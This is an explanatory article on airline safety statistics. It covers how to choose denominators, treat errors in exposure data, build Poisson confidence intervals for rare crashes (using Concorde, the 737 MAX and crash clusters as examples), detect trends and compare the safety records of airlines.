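The figures for 2008–2014 in Barnett (2015), in *World Airline Safety*, add up to 208 million flights, 58.4 full-loss equivalents, 18 billion passengers and 3,416 deaths. The death risk was 1 in 3.6 million per flight and 1 in 5.3 million per boarding. The two risks differ only because the average load was about 58 passengers in fatal accidents and 87 on all flights. The average for fatal accidents weights each accident by the share of passengers killed. In the richest countries the two loads were almost equal, at about 80, and both risks were 1 in 25 million.

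Death risk per boarding therefore suits a passenger who wants to know the chance of being killed. Death risk per flight is better for judging how well airlines prevent crashes and help people survive them, and it depends less on how many seats were full. Even after changing his preferred measure, Barnett considered significance tests based on death counts "all but useless" because a few large crashes dominate the total. He used the percentages killed instead.

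Barnett's 2007 comparison also suggests that the denominator matters less when average flight length is stable. For American domestic flights, he correlated the yearly values of each measure with death risk per flight, where 1 means that two measures move together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.41 for fatal accidents per departure, 0.35 for fatal accidents per flight hour, 0.56 for deaths per passenger and 0.57 for deaths per passenger-mile. Replacing fatal accidents with deaths made more difference than replacing departures with hours, probably because the average length of an American domestic flight changed little from year to year. The denominator can matter more in comparisons between short-haul and long-haul airlines, or between aircraft and cars, because trip lengths differ more.

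### The unit of the FAA's target

The Department of Transportation's plan for fiscal year 2026 sets a target of at most 4.4 deaths "per million persons on board" for commercial airlines. The unit should almost certainly be "per 100 million", although the plan uses "per million" in both the table of goals and the explanation below it.

ICAO's worldwide rate for 2025 was 78 deaths per billion passengers, or 0.078 per million. A target of 4.4 per million would allow American airlines a rate 56 times as high as the world's. At 4.4 per 100 million, the target is a little over half the world rate.

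Older documents count deaths per 100 million people on board. The FAA's *Portfolio of Goals* set a limit of 7.6 for fiscal year 2012. *Reduce Aviation Fatalities* (2019), a government progress report, lists targets falling from 6.7 in 2016 to 5.7 in 2020, and actual rates between 0.1 and 0.6 up to 2019. The previous version of the current goal, published as *Aviation Safety*, gives the same 4.4 per 100 million.

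Whether the FAA met its target depends on the unit. The collision near Washington in January 2025, the worst American airline accident in years, killed 64 people on the airliner. Assuming American airlines carried about a billion people that fiscal year, the collision alone produced 6.4 deaths per 100 million people carried, which is above the limit of 4.4. In the unit as printed, deaths per million, the rate is 0.064, far below the limit.

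### Errors in the exposure data

Exposure data are estimates too, though their large numbers make them look more solid than accident counts. IATA (2026) takes most of its flight totals from OAG, a company that compiles airline schedules. Boeing uses operators' reports for its own aircraft and data from Cirium, another aviation data company, for the rest. Barnett has taken most of his passenger totals from the World Bank, which bases them on ICAO data. These sources can give different totals even when each is accurate for its own purpose.

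A flight total that leaves out turboprops inflates any rate that includes turboprop accidents. IATA's rates imply about 35 million jet flights and 3.7 million turboprop flights in 2025. Turboprops flew fewer than 10% of the flights but had 15 of the 51 accidents. Dividing all 51 accidents by the jet flights alone would give 1.46 accidents per million flights instead of 1.32.

Charter flights are harder to count because a schedule may not list them. IATA counts accidents on them, so its rates will be too high if its flight total misses some of these flights. The effect could be large in small groups. IATA's rate for turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States, based on four accidents, implies about 62,000 flights in 2025, or 170 a day across the region. If the true number of flights were twice as high, the rate would halve.

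IATA's figures for 2024 show how much revisions can change an accident rate. IATA (2025) originally reported 40.6 million flights and 46 accidents for 2024, or 1.13 accidents per million flights. A year later IATA put 2024 at 37.9 million flights and 54 accidents, or 1.42 per million. The lower flight total alone would have raised the rate to 1.21, and the eight extra accidents account for the rest of the increase. The 2025 rate of 1.32 is 7% lower than the revised 2024 rate but 17% higher than the original one.

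Exposure is less certain still for general aviation, which includes private flying, homebuilt aircraft, helicopters and balloons. Its pilots do not publish schedules, so the FAA estimates their flight hours through a survey. The Department of Transportation reports 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in fiscal year 2024, against a target of 0.91 for 2026. If the survey overstated the hours by 10%, the true rate would be 0.75. The hours would have to be overstated by about a third for the true rate to reach the target, but a 10% error could easily hide a change from one year to the next or create a false one.

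Flight hours are also a poor measure of exposure for this kind of flying. An hour in which a student pilot practises ten landings counts the same as an hour in which a pilot cruises and lands once. Departures or landings would probably be a better measure, but using them requires a reliable count.

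## Estimating a rate from a handful of accidents

In 2025, airlines had four fatal accidents in 38 million departures, an observed rate of 0.11 per million. Passengers and regulators want to know how dangerous flying was, which depends on the underlying rate, the average if airlines kept flying under the same conditions for a very long time. The two rates can differ because airlines taking exactly the same care could have had two fatal accidents that year, or six. The task is to work out which underlying rates could reasonably have produced four.

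### The Poisson model

Suppose that every flight has a small chance of a fatal accident and that the outcome of one flight does not affect another. Multiplying the underlying rate by the number of departures gives the expected number of accidents, μ. The probability of seeing exactly *k* accidents is then

*P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) ÷ k!*

where e is about 2.718 and *k!* is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! is 1). If the expected number is four, the chance of exactly four accidents is 256 × 0.0183 ÷ 24, or about 20%. Airlines with this constant level of risk would have no fatal accidents in about 2% of years and eight or more in about 5%.

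The standard deviation of a Poisson count, a measure of how far it typically is from its average μ, is the square root of μ. A count that averages 100 typically differs from that average by ten, or 10%, while a count that averages four typically differs by two, or 50%.

The model assumes that the expected number of accidents stays constant over the period, that accidents are independent, and that they happen one at a time, none of which is strictly true of airlines.

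### An exact interval for a count

The limits on μ exclude values that are hard to reconcile with the observed count. With four accidents, the lower limit is 1.09, the value of μ at which four *or more* accidents would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 10.24, the value at which four *or fewer* would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 38 million departures gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.27 fatal accidents per million departures.

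A spreadsheet can find both limits from the chi-squared distribution, which is mathematically related to the Poisson:

*lower limit = CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2k) ÷ 2*

*upper limit = CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2k + 2) ÷ 2*

For a count of zero the lower limit is zero.

| Events observed | Example | 95% interval for the expected number | Limits as multiples of the observed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hull losses of the Boeing 747-8 | 0 to 3.7 | Not defined |
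| 1 | Hull losses of Concorde | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.03 and 5.6 |
| 4 | ICAO's fatal accidents, 2025 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 0.27 and 2.6 |
| 10 | ICAO's fatal accidents, 2024 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.48 and 1.8 |
| 31 | Boeing's fatal accidents, 2016–2025 | 21.1 to 44.0 | 0.68 and 1.4 |
| 85 | ICAO's accidents of all kinds, 2025 | 67.9 to 105.1 | 0.80 and 1.2 |

Statisticians call these intervals exact because they come directly from the Poisson formula instead of an approximation. If the model holds, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true value. A common shortcut, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, works reasonably well for 85 accidents but badly for very small counts. For four accidents it gives 0.1 to 7.9, and both limits are too low. For one accident it gives a negative lower limit.

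Even ten years of Boeing's data leave the estimated rate uncertain by roughly a third in either direction. The flight counts contain errors too, but an error of a few per cent matters little by comparison.

### From ten fatal accidents to four

ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, and the rate fell by 60%, from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. ICAO called this "a significant achievement". It published no statistical test and may not have meant "significant" in the statistical sense, but many readers will take the phrase as evidence that flying became safer.

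The interval for 2024, when airlines made about 37 million departures, is 0.13 to 0.50 per million, which overlaps the 2025 interval of 0.03 to 0.27. This overlap does not rule out a real difference between the two years. Intervals for counts of 20 and 8 overlap, yet comparing those counts directly gives fairly good evidence of a difference.

The two years had 14 fatal accidents between them. If the underlying rate did not change and traffic was equal, each accident was as likely to fall in one year as in the other, like the toss of a coin. Of the 16,384 possible sequences of 14 tosses, 1,471 have four heads or fewer, so the chance of four or fewer accidents in the second year is 9%. A rise of the same size would have attracted as much attention as a fall, so the usual practice is to double this figure, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.18. Allowing for the slightly heavier traffic in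 2025 lowers it to 0.16. If the risk had not changed, a difference this large would therefore occur in about one pair of years out of six. The fall is not significant by the usual standard of a p-value below 0.05.

The same method gives an interval for the size of the change. The best estimate is a fall of 61%, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 91% to a rise of 35%, so they show neither that the risk fell nor that it stayed the same. Comparing two single years is a weak test. With equal traffic, a fall from ten accidents to three would also have missed the standard (p = 0.09), and only a fall to two or fewer would have met it. If each level had lasted two years, giving 20 accidents and then 8, the p-value would have been 0.04.

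A fall of this size is also not unusual over a longer period. If airlines had a constant average of seven fatal accidents a year, about one decade in four would contain a year with ten or more followed by a year with four or fewer.

The baseline year, 2024, was also poor by other measures. ICAO counted 95 accidents of all kinds that year, up from 66 in 2023, and the rate rose from 1.87 to 2.56 per million departures. The p-value for that rise is about 0.06, so the evidence that accidents became more frequent in 2024 is stronger than the evidence that fatal accidents became rarer in 2025. The p-value for the fall from 95 accidents to 85 is about 0.4. IATA's rise from seven fatal accidents to eight, under its wider definition, is not evidence of a change in the rate.

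### When there have been no accidents

If *n* flights have each had the same small chance *p* of an accident, the chance that all of them were safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record satisfies

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p = 3 ÷ n*

This is the rule of three. It assigns the full 5% error probability to the upper limit, because the lower limit is zero when the count is zero. If the upper limit gets only 2.5%, as in the table above, the 3 becomes 3.7.

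Boeing records no hull losses for its 747-8 in fewer than one million departures. The upper limit on its hull loss rate is therefore more than 3 per million. All jets since 1959 have averaged 1.05 per million, so the 747-8's record does not show that it is safer than that average. It would take about 2.9 million departures without a loss to show that, and about 11 million to show a rate below the 737 MAX's 0.27 per million.

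The rule applies only to a real zero, which the 787's in Boeing's table is not.

The kind of flying that produced the zero also matters. A small fleet with hand-picked crews may have a clean record that it would not keep in ordinary service. The 747-8, though, has much in common with earlier 747s, and a more elaborate estimate could use their record as well, but it would have to assume that the types are alike.

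### Concorde

The supersonic Concorde entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accidents or hull losses until 25 July 2000, when an Air France Concorde caught fire while taking off from Paris and crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. The crash raised Concorde's hull loss rate from zero to 11.64 per million flights, according to a Washington Post article by Don Phillips that SeoulMan (2000) reposted in the travel forum thread *Aircraft Safety Statistics*. That was the worst rate for any jet then in service. The next worst that Phillips mentions was 6.54, for the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. Four early jets that airlines had already retired, including the Comet, had a combined rate of 15.51.

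Later figures differ a little because Boeing revises its departure data. Its summary for 1959–2001 gives Concorde a rate of 12.02 per million departures, against 1.72 for all jets, and its summary for 1959–2003 gives 11.36 against 1.65. With one loss, a rate of 12.02 implies about 83,000 departures over Concorde's whole career. According to Phillips, the worldwide fleet of 737s flew more hours in a week than Concorde ever had.

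With so few flights, the crash changed the estimate far more than it changed the evidence:

| | Hull losses | Estimated rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 0 | 0 | 0 to 44 |
| After the crash | 1 | 12 | 0.3 to 67 |

Before July 2000, Concorde's record was compatible with a rate 25 times the average for all jets, so nobody had good statistical grounds for calling it the safest airliner in the world. After the crash that month, its record was still compatible with a rate well below average. A jet of exactly average safety would have had about a 13% chance of at least one loss in 83,000 departures, so the crash by itself is weak evidence that Concorde was worse than other jets. Calculating the rate a few days after the crash also makes Concorde look worse, because a type's calculated rate jumps at its first crash and then falls with each safe departure.

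Concorde's less serious events provided better evidence. After the crash, the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) searched the archives of manufacturers, airlines and authorities for earlier trouble with tyres and landing gear. Its *Concorde Accident Report* (2022) lists 57 tyre bursts or deflations since the aircraft entered service, about one for every 1,500 departures. The 95% interval for a count of 57 is 43 to 74, so this rate is known to within about 30%. For the hull loss rate, the upper end of the interval is more than 200 times the lower end.

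Twelve of the 57 events damaged the wings or fuel tanks, and in six of them something pierced a tank. The worst was at Washington in June 1979, when debris from a failed wheel and tyre made holes that leaked four kilograms of fuel a second. Engineers who studied it concluded that tyre bursts were more likely and more dangerous than had been assumed when the aircraft was certified. The aircraft then got stronger wheels and tyres and a system to detect under-inflated tyres, but after tests in 1980 the engineers decided that the underside of the wing did not need protection. In 2000 a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner cut a tyre during the take-off run, and a fire broke out under the left wing.

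None of this gives a crash rate. None of the 57 events involved a fire or a ruptured tank, and only one of the six punctures came from a piece of tyre. The events did show that Concorde had a recurring problem while its accident rate was still zero.

### Why deaths vary more than accidents

The crash of Air India 171 accounts for 67% of the deaths in ICAO's figures for 2025. Average deaths per fatal accident rose from 30 in 2024 to 97 in 2025. An annual death toll depends on both the number of fatal accidents and the number of people killed in each, which ranges from one to several hundred.

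If crashes follow the Poisson model, the standard deviation of the total can be estimated from the crashes themselves:

*standard deviation of deaths ≈ √(sum of the squares of the deaths in each accident)*

Squaring gives large crashes much more weight. IATA counted seven accidents in 2025 that killed people on board. Their squared death counts add up to about 65,000, of which Air India 171 contributes 58,000. The standard deviation is therefore about 255 deaths, or 65% of the total of 394. If each accident had killed the same number of people, the standard deviation would have been 38% of the total.

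Dividing the square of the total deaths by the sum of the squares of the deaths in each accident gives 2.4, so the death toll from these seven accidents is about as unreliable as a total from two or three crashes of equal size. IATA's on-board deaths rose by 150 between 2024 and 2025, much less than one standard deviation.

A frequent mistake is to apply the Poisson model directly to deaths. For 394 deaths it gives an interval of about 356 to 435, which is far too narrow because the model treats each death as an independent event, even though 241 people died in the single crash of Air India 171. An analyst who used this interval would report a highly significant rise in danger in 2025, and a highly significant fall in the next year without the loss of a large airliner.

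In most years this method underestimates the standard deviation. It uses only the crashes that happened, and in a typical year none of them involves a full wide-body jet, even though the possibility of such a crash is part of the risk.

### Flights with unequal risk

The Poisson model seems to require every flight to carry the same risk, but the risk varies widely. By IATA's count, airlines based in North Asia had 0.16 accidents per million flights in 2025, while African airlines had 7.86, about 50 times the rate.

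Even if flights have different risks, the total number of accidents follows the Poisson model almost exactly, provided that the flights are independent and each one's risk is tiny. The interval for the worldwide rate therefore remains valid, but that rate is an average, and most passengers face a risk above or below it.

When some flights are riskier than others, a change in the mix of flights can raise the worldwide accident rate even if no airline becomes less safe. IATA's figures imply that African airlines made about 0.9 million flights in 2025. If they had made twice as many at the same accident rate, and nothing had changed at other airlines, the worldwide rate would have risen by 11%. Neither a confidence interval nor a p-value would reveal that the mix caused the rise, because the worldwide rate really would have risen.

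The Poisson interval is too narrow when something changes the risk of many flights at once, such as a severe winter, a war near busy air routes or a fault in a common aircraft type. The count then varies both by chance and because the expected number of accidents changes.

### Clusters

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. A TransAsia aircraft crashed in Taiwan on 23 July, and an Air Algérie flight crashed in Africa on 24 July. The three disasters killed 462 people in eight days, according to the BBC's *How odd is a cluster of plane crashes?*, and many people wondered whether flying had suddenly become dangerous.

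In *Another tragic cluster* (Understanding Uncertainty, 2014), the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter calculated the chance of three or more crashes in eight days. Commercial flights with 18 or more passengers had crashed 91 times in the ten years from 2004 to 2013, or once every 40 days on average. At that rate, the expected number in any eight days is 0.2, and the Poisson formula puts the chance of three or more at about 1 in 1,000.

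But nobody had picked those eight days in advance. People noticed them because of the crashes, and would have noticed any other eight days with as many. Ten years contain 456 separate eight-day periods, and the chance that at least one has three or more crashes is 41%. A cluster can start on any day, not only at the start of one of these periods, and Spiegelhalter put the chance at 59% after allowing for this. Three was the most likely number of crashes for the worst eight days of a decade.

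A reader who commented on the article simulated the problem by scattering 91 crashes at random over ten years, and found three within eight days in 76% of the simulations. A rough calculation supports the higher figure. The chance that at least two more crashes follow a given crash within eight days is about 1.7%, so 91 crashes should produce about 1.6 such clusters in a decade. The chance of at least one is then close to 80%, or a little less because some clusters overlap. StatsChat's *Air flight crash risk* (2014) also recommends simulation as the easier method, and notes that the three disasters of July 2014 had unrelated causes. Whichever figure is right, a cluster like this was more likely than not in ten years.

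### Accidents with a shared cause

Some clusters of accidents share a cause. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. In both cases, a faulty sensor led the same flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The two accidents were not independent, because the whole fleet still had the software that caused the first crash.

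Suppose that the MAX had made half a million flights by then, and that its risk was 0.1 fatal accidents per million departures, roughly the rate for all jets. It would have had about a 1 in 800 chance of two or more fatal accidents. As with the eight days in July 2014, we have to allow for the fact that nobody chose the type beforehand. Boeing's table lists 32 types, and on the same assumptions the chance that at least one of them would begin this badly is about 4%, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. The flight recorders were far more convincing than the count because they showed the same pattern in both crashes.

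A count carries less information when accidents share causes. If the ten fatal accidents of 2024 had been five pairs, each pair with a single cause, they would amount to only five independent events. The interval for five events is 1.6 to 11.7, which doubles to 3.2 to 23.3 accidents, compared with 4.8 to 18.4 for ten independent accidents. Boeing counts a collision between two airliners as two accidents, which has the same effect.

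Accidents can also make later accidents less likely. Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, Boeing changed the software, and the type has had no hull loss since. Boeing's published rate of 0.27 per million implies about 7.4 million departures by the end of 2025. On the assumption above, the first half million had a rate of 4 per million, and the remaining 6.9 million had a rate of zero with an upper limit of 0.43. The published rate averages the two periods, so it doesn't estimate the risk passengers faced in early 2019 or the risk they face now.

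## Telling a trend from chance

The risk of dying on an airline flight has fallen by a factor of about 39 since the 1970s, far more than chance could explain. It is harder to tell whether the risk is still falling, and how fast, because recent years have had so few fatal accidents.

### Five decades of death risk

According to MIT, *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) combines data from the Flight Safety Foundation, the World Bank and IATA to calculate death risk per boarding (passengers killed divided by passengers carried), counting both accidents and deliberate attacks. The last two columns below are calculated from its results, using the midpoint of each period.

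| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on previous period | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times | 7.3% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times | 5.4% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times | 7.0% |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times | 10.2% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times | 7.1% |

Barnett and Reig Torra conclude that the risk falls by about 7% a year, halving every decade. That is a fair summary of the whole record, but the pace has varied. Barnett told MIT News in 2020 that the latest improvement, in 2008–2017, was "closer to a factor of three".

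The most recent drop in risk is the least certain. Assuming 16 billion boardings in 2018–2022, the risk of 1 in 13.7 million corresponds to about 1,170 deaths, most of them in a few large crashes. If those deaths are statistically equivalent to ten crashes of equal size, the 95% interval runs from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 28 million. On its own, the 2018–2022 figure is therefore barely distinguishable from the previous decade's 1 in 7.9 million.

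Which deaths are counted also affects the slope. The paper leaves out the 2021 bombing at Kabul airport, which killed 170 Afghans, according to *Flying on a plane is safer now than ever before, study finds* (Desmarais, 2024). Many of the victims were hoping to board evacuation flights, so the omission is defensible. Including the victims would change the risk to about 1 in 12 million and reduce the annual fall since 2008–2017 from 7% to about 5%.

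Barnett and Reig Torra also estimate that Covid-19 infections on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths, roughly four times as many as accidents and deliberate attacks caused in the same five years. They describe this estimate as imprecise and report it separately from the long-term trend, which covers only accidents and attacks.

### Other measures of the same decline

| Measure | Periods compared | Total fall | Fall per year | Time to halve |
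|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, all accidents per departure | 2006–2015 and 2016–2025 | 35% | 4.2% | 16 years |
| Boeing, hull losses per departure | 2006–2015 and 2016–2025 | 58% | 8.3% | 8 years |
| Boeing, fatal accidents per departure | 2006–2015 and 2016–2025 | 60% | 8.8% | 8 years |
| IATA, fatal accidents per flight | 2012–2016 and 2021–2025 | 38% | 5.1% | 13 years |

The halving time ranges from 8 to 16 years, partly because the events counted differ. Boeing's total includes tail strikes and other damage that rarely kills anyone, and these have declined more slowly than crashes.

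Chance accounts for some of the rest. The newest edition of Boeing's summary omits the number of fatal accidents in 2006–2015, but the edition for 2015 gives 65 in 226.8 million departures. The next decade had 31 in about 277 million. If the risk had stayed the same, a difference this large would occur about once in 100,000 comparisons. The 95% interval for the fall in the accident rate is wide, from 39% to 75%.

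IATA's improvement, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million, is less certain. IATA's release does not give the number of flights in the earlier period. Assuming about 37 million a year, the two periods had roughly 53 and 31 fatal accidents, and the interval for the fall in the rate runs from almost zero to about 60%. Both Boeing's and IATA's figures are consistent with a rate that halves every decade.

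### Moving averages and regression

A moving average, such as the one Airbus uses, replaces each year's figure with the average of the last five or ten years. If the risk doubled tomorrow, a five-year average would take five years to show the full increase. The average can also improve in a bad year if the year dropping out of the window was worse. Broderick reports in *Aviation Safety Trends Improving Despite Challenging 2024* that moving averages kept improving in 2024 even though fatal accident risk had doubled in a year.

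Moving averages also make weak evidence look stronger. Two consecutive five-year averages share four years of data, so five improvements in a row are much weaker evidence than five independent improvements would be.

Log-linear Poisson regression uses each year's accidents once. It assumes that the accident rate changes by a constant percentage every year:

*expected accidents in year t = flights in year t × e^(a + b × t)*

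Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* the slope. A computer finds the values that make the observed counts most probable. If *b* is −0.07, the rate falls by about 7% a year and halves in about ten years (0.693 ÷ 0.07). Fitting an ordinary straight line to the logarithms of the yearly rates would fail if any year had no accidents, because zero has no logarithm. It would also give a year with two accidents as much weight as a year with 20.

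Accidents that killed passengers averaged 14.7 a year in 2000–2009, 8.6 in 2010–2019 and 3.6 in 2020–2024, according to Hayes in *Flying safer than ever*, an article for the data company Cirium. The totals are therefore 147, 86 and 18. A Poisson regression on these totals, without adjusting for traffic, gives a fall of 6.5% a year (95% interval 4.6% to 8.4%). The best estimate is that the number of accidents halves every 10 years, with a 95% interval of 8 to 15 years.

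This result depends on a smooth trend and independent accidents. If accidents cluster, the true uncertainty is larger.

### Start years, windows and the pandemic

Barnett's *Aviation Safety* (2020) notes that accidents killed eight of more than four billion airline passengers in 2017. That is about 1 in 500 million, some 60 times better than the decade's average. A trend line starting in 2017 would show flying becoming much more dangerous, and one ending that year would show it becoming much safer. Anyone who chooses the period after looking at the data can produce either result.

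Longer windows have the same problem to a lesser degree. Hayes gives one death per 27 million passengers for 2020–2024, about half the risk Barnett and Reig Torra give for 2018–2022. Their window includes the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and his does not. They also count attacks. If the two figures were read as a trend, the risk would appear to halve in two years.

The pandemic distorts comparisons of accident counts because it reduced the number of flights. The IATA release reproduced in *IATA Annual Safety Report 2024*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, compares seven fatal accidents in 2024 with a five-year average of five, an excess of 40%. But IATA originally put the number of flights at 40.6 million in 2024 and the five-year average at 31.8 million, so the excess per flight was about 10%.

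Low traffic also exaggerates the fall in Hayes's counts. If airlines had flown as much throughout 2020–2024 as they did in 2024, at the same risk, there would have been about 23 accidents, not 18. The regression would then give a fall of 5.9% a year instead of 6.5%.

Dividing by flights or passengers removes this distortion, but it cannot show whether flying became safer or riskier during the pandemic. Airlines lost experienced staff and later hired replacements in a hurry, so the risk could plausibly have risen. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024), a reprint of a Flight Safety Foundation article, reports Barnett and Reig Torra's estimates of the risk as 1 in 11.1 million from January 2018 to February 2020 and 1 in 17 million from March 2020 to December 2022. If the risk had kept falling by 7% a year, as it had earlier, it would have been about 1 in 12 million and 1 in 15 million. The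 differences are well within chance, which supports their conclusion that the pandemic "caused no deviation from the trend".

### How large a change would show up

At IATA's average rate for 2021–2025, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, a year with 38.7 million flights should have about 6.9 fatal accidents. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the risk has risen, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the risk had not changed, the Poisson model would give 11 or more accidents in 9% of such years, and 12 or more in 4.9%. The regulator therefore needs at least 12 accidents to reject the hypothesis of no change.

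If the risk rose by half, the expected number would be 10.35, and the count would reach 12 in only 34% of years. In the other years, the regulator would conclude that nothing had changed.

| Length of record | Expected with no change | Count needed | Chance of detecting a rise of one half | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6.9 | 12 | 34% | 72% |
| Five years | 34.5 | 45 | 84% | More than 99% |

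Improvements are just as hard to detect. A single year would need two or fewer fatal accidents to show a fall in risk, and that would happen in only one year in three even if the risk had halved.

Five years of data make detection likely, but by then the higher risk would have caused about 17 extra fatal accidents. The table also overstates the chance of detection, because it assumes the old rate is known exactly. If the regulator had to estimate that rate from another five years of data, the chance of detecting a 50% rise would fall from 84% to about 58%.

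A gradual trend takes even longer to detect. Suppose the risk halves every decade while traffic grows enough to keep the expected number near 6.9 a year. After five years, a typical 95% interval for the annual change in risk would run from a fall of 26% to a rise of 18%. It would take about 14 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline.

### The United States from 2009 to 2025

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. In August 2024, AFP's *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) still called it the last major commercial airline disaster in the United States. The next was the collision near Washington on 29 January 2025, almost 16 years after the Colgan crash.

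Sixteen clean years could rule out a high crash rate, but could not distinguish between several low ones.

| Average time between major crashes | Chance of 16 years without one |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.03% |
| 5 years | 4% |
| 10 years | 20% |
| 20 years | 45% |
| 50 years | 73% |

On the day before the collision, the 95% interval for the average time between major crashes excluded anything shorter than 4.3 years. The record was good evidence that American airlines did not average a major crash every two or three years, but it provided no evidence that such crashes had stopped.

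A period without a major crash can also include deaths. Two passengers on scheduled flights by US airlines died in accidents during the run. One died in April 2018, when debris from a failed engine broke a window on a Southwest Airlines 737, and the other in October 2019, when a PenAir turboprop overran the runway at Unalaska, Alaska. The run without a passenger death therefore lasted only about nine years.

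The usual description of the run leaves out other fatal accidents. An Asiana Airlines 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013, killing three passengers, but the airline was South Korean. Cargo crashes killed two UPS pilots in 2013 and three people on an Atlas Air 767 in 2019. Boeing's 2015 edition lists 11 fatal accidents and 26 deaths on board for American and Canadian jets in 2006–2015, including cargo flights. The Colgan crash is not among them because Boeing leaves out turboprops.

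The Washington collision killed 60 passengers, raising the number of passenger deaths since Colgan from two to 62 and making a measure based on deaths 31 times worse. As with Concorde, the evidence about the underlying rate changed much less. By the end of 2025 there had been one major crash in almost 17 years, which is compatible with an average gap between crashes of anywhere from 3 to about 670 years. If such crashes happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of at least one in that period would have been 57%.

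An accident rate measured from just after the Colgan crash to the next crash should count only the second crash. Counting both would double the estimated rate.

The crash count therefore gives no reason to think that American flying became more dangerous shortly before 2025. Anthony Brickhouse, a professor of aviation sciences at Embry-Riddle University, said he "wasn't shocked" by the collision, but he cited two or three years of close calls around American airports, not crashes (Ma, 2025, *An 'aerial version of Moore's Law' has dramatically improved safety*).

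### Was there a reversal in 2024 and 2025?

The figures for 2024 and 2025 look bad compared with 2023. IATA initially reported one fatal accident for 2023. It reported seven for 2024 and eight for 2025. ICAO's counts of accidents and deaths were also well above their 2023 levels in both years.

But 2023 had exceptionally few fatal accidents. If 6.9 are expected each year, one or none should occur in about one year in 125. The figures were therefore likely to worsen afterwards even if the risk had not changed. Eight or more fatal accidents should occur in 39% of years, so IATA's count for 2025 was ordinary. ICAO also notes that the 2024 accident figures were lower than before the pandemic.

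A fairer test compares 2024–2025 with 2021–2023. IATA's figures imply about 31 fatal accidents over the five years, 15 of them in the last two. The rate rose 17% between the two periods, from about one per 6 million flights to one per 5.1 million. The 95% interval for this change runs from roughly half the earlier rate to two and a half times that rate, so the data are consistent with a serious reversal, no change, or a continued fall of 7% a year.

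Death risk per boarding gives no clearer sign of a reversal. Hayes counts 238 passengers killed among about five billion in 2024. For 2025, Calder reports in *How safe was air travel in 2025?* that the four fatal accidents to passenger aircraft listed by the Dutch consultancy To70 killed 366 passengers and crew. Dividing the combined deaths by about ten billion boardings gives roughly 1 in 16 million. Barnett and Reig Torra's trend would predict about 1 in 19 million. The difference is small, given that two crashes caused most of the deaths. Including deaths from attacks, as their measure does, would widen the gap somewhat.

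The fatal accident rate reported by To70 fell from about one in five million flights in 2024 to one in seven million in 2025. Its safety expert, Adrian Young, still warned that there was "absolutely no room for complacency". The statistics support his caution because they do not rule out a moderate increase in risk.

No comparable worldwide count yet exists for 2026, because IATA, Boeing and ICAO publish their figures the following year. In November a Ukrainian news site repeated the familiar summary that crashes had increased in recent years but flying had not become less safe (Китова, 2026, *Авиакатастрофы участились*, "Air crashes have become more frequent"). If traffic in 2026 is similar to 2025, IATA would have to count at least 12 fatal accidents in 2026 for that year alone to show a rise in risk.

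## Ranking airlines and countries by safety record

At IATA's average fatal accident rate for 2021–2025, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would average one fatal accident about every 11 years, so many such airlines have none in a decade.

| Airline's underlying risk | Chance of no fatal accident in ten years |
|---|---|
| Half the average | 64% |
| Average | 41% |
| Twice the average | 17% |
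| Four times the average | 3% |

If an airline makes about 500,000 flights a year, a clean record over a decade is fairly good evidence that it is not four times as dangerous as average, but does little to distinguish a good airline from an ordinary one. A regulator would need about 50 million flights, or a century of this airline's operations, to have an 80% chance of detecting that an airline was twice as dangerous as average, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

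### The records of American airlines

In Flight Safety Digest, Barnett and Wang also broke down the big American airlines' full-loss equivalents on domestic flights in 1987–1996 by airline.

| Airline | Full-loss equivalents | Flights (millions) | Death risk per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0 | 7.2 | 0 |
| TWA | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.16 | 8.5 | 1 in 53 million |
| Continental | 0.32 | 4.5 | 1 in 14 million |
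| United | 1.40 | 6.5 | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Northwest | 1.21 | 4.9 | 1 in 4 million |
| USAir | 3.53 | 8.6 | 1 in 2.5 million |

USAir made 19% of the flights but had 53% of the full-loss equivalents. To test whether bad luck could explain this, Barnett and Wang assumed that all the airlines were equally safe, so that each airline's chance of having any one of the 15 fatal accidents equaled its share of flights. The unluckiest airline would then have had a share as large as USAir's about 11% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the table does not establish that USAir was more dangerous than the others.

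TWA's zero also depends on the table's exclusion of international flights. In July 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 bound for Paris crashed off New York, killing everyone on board.

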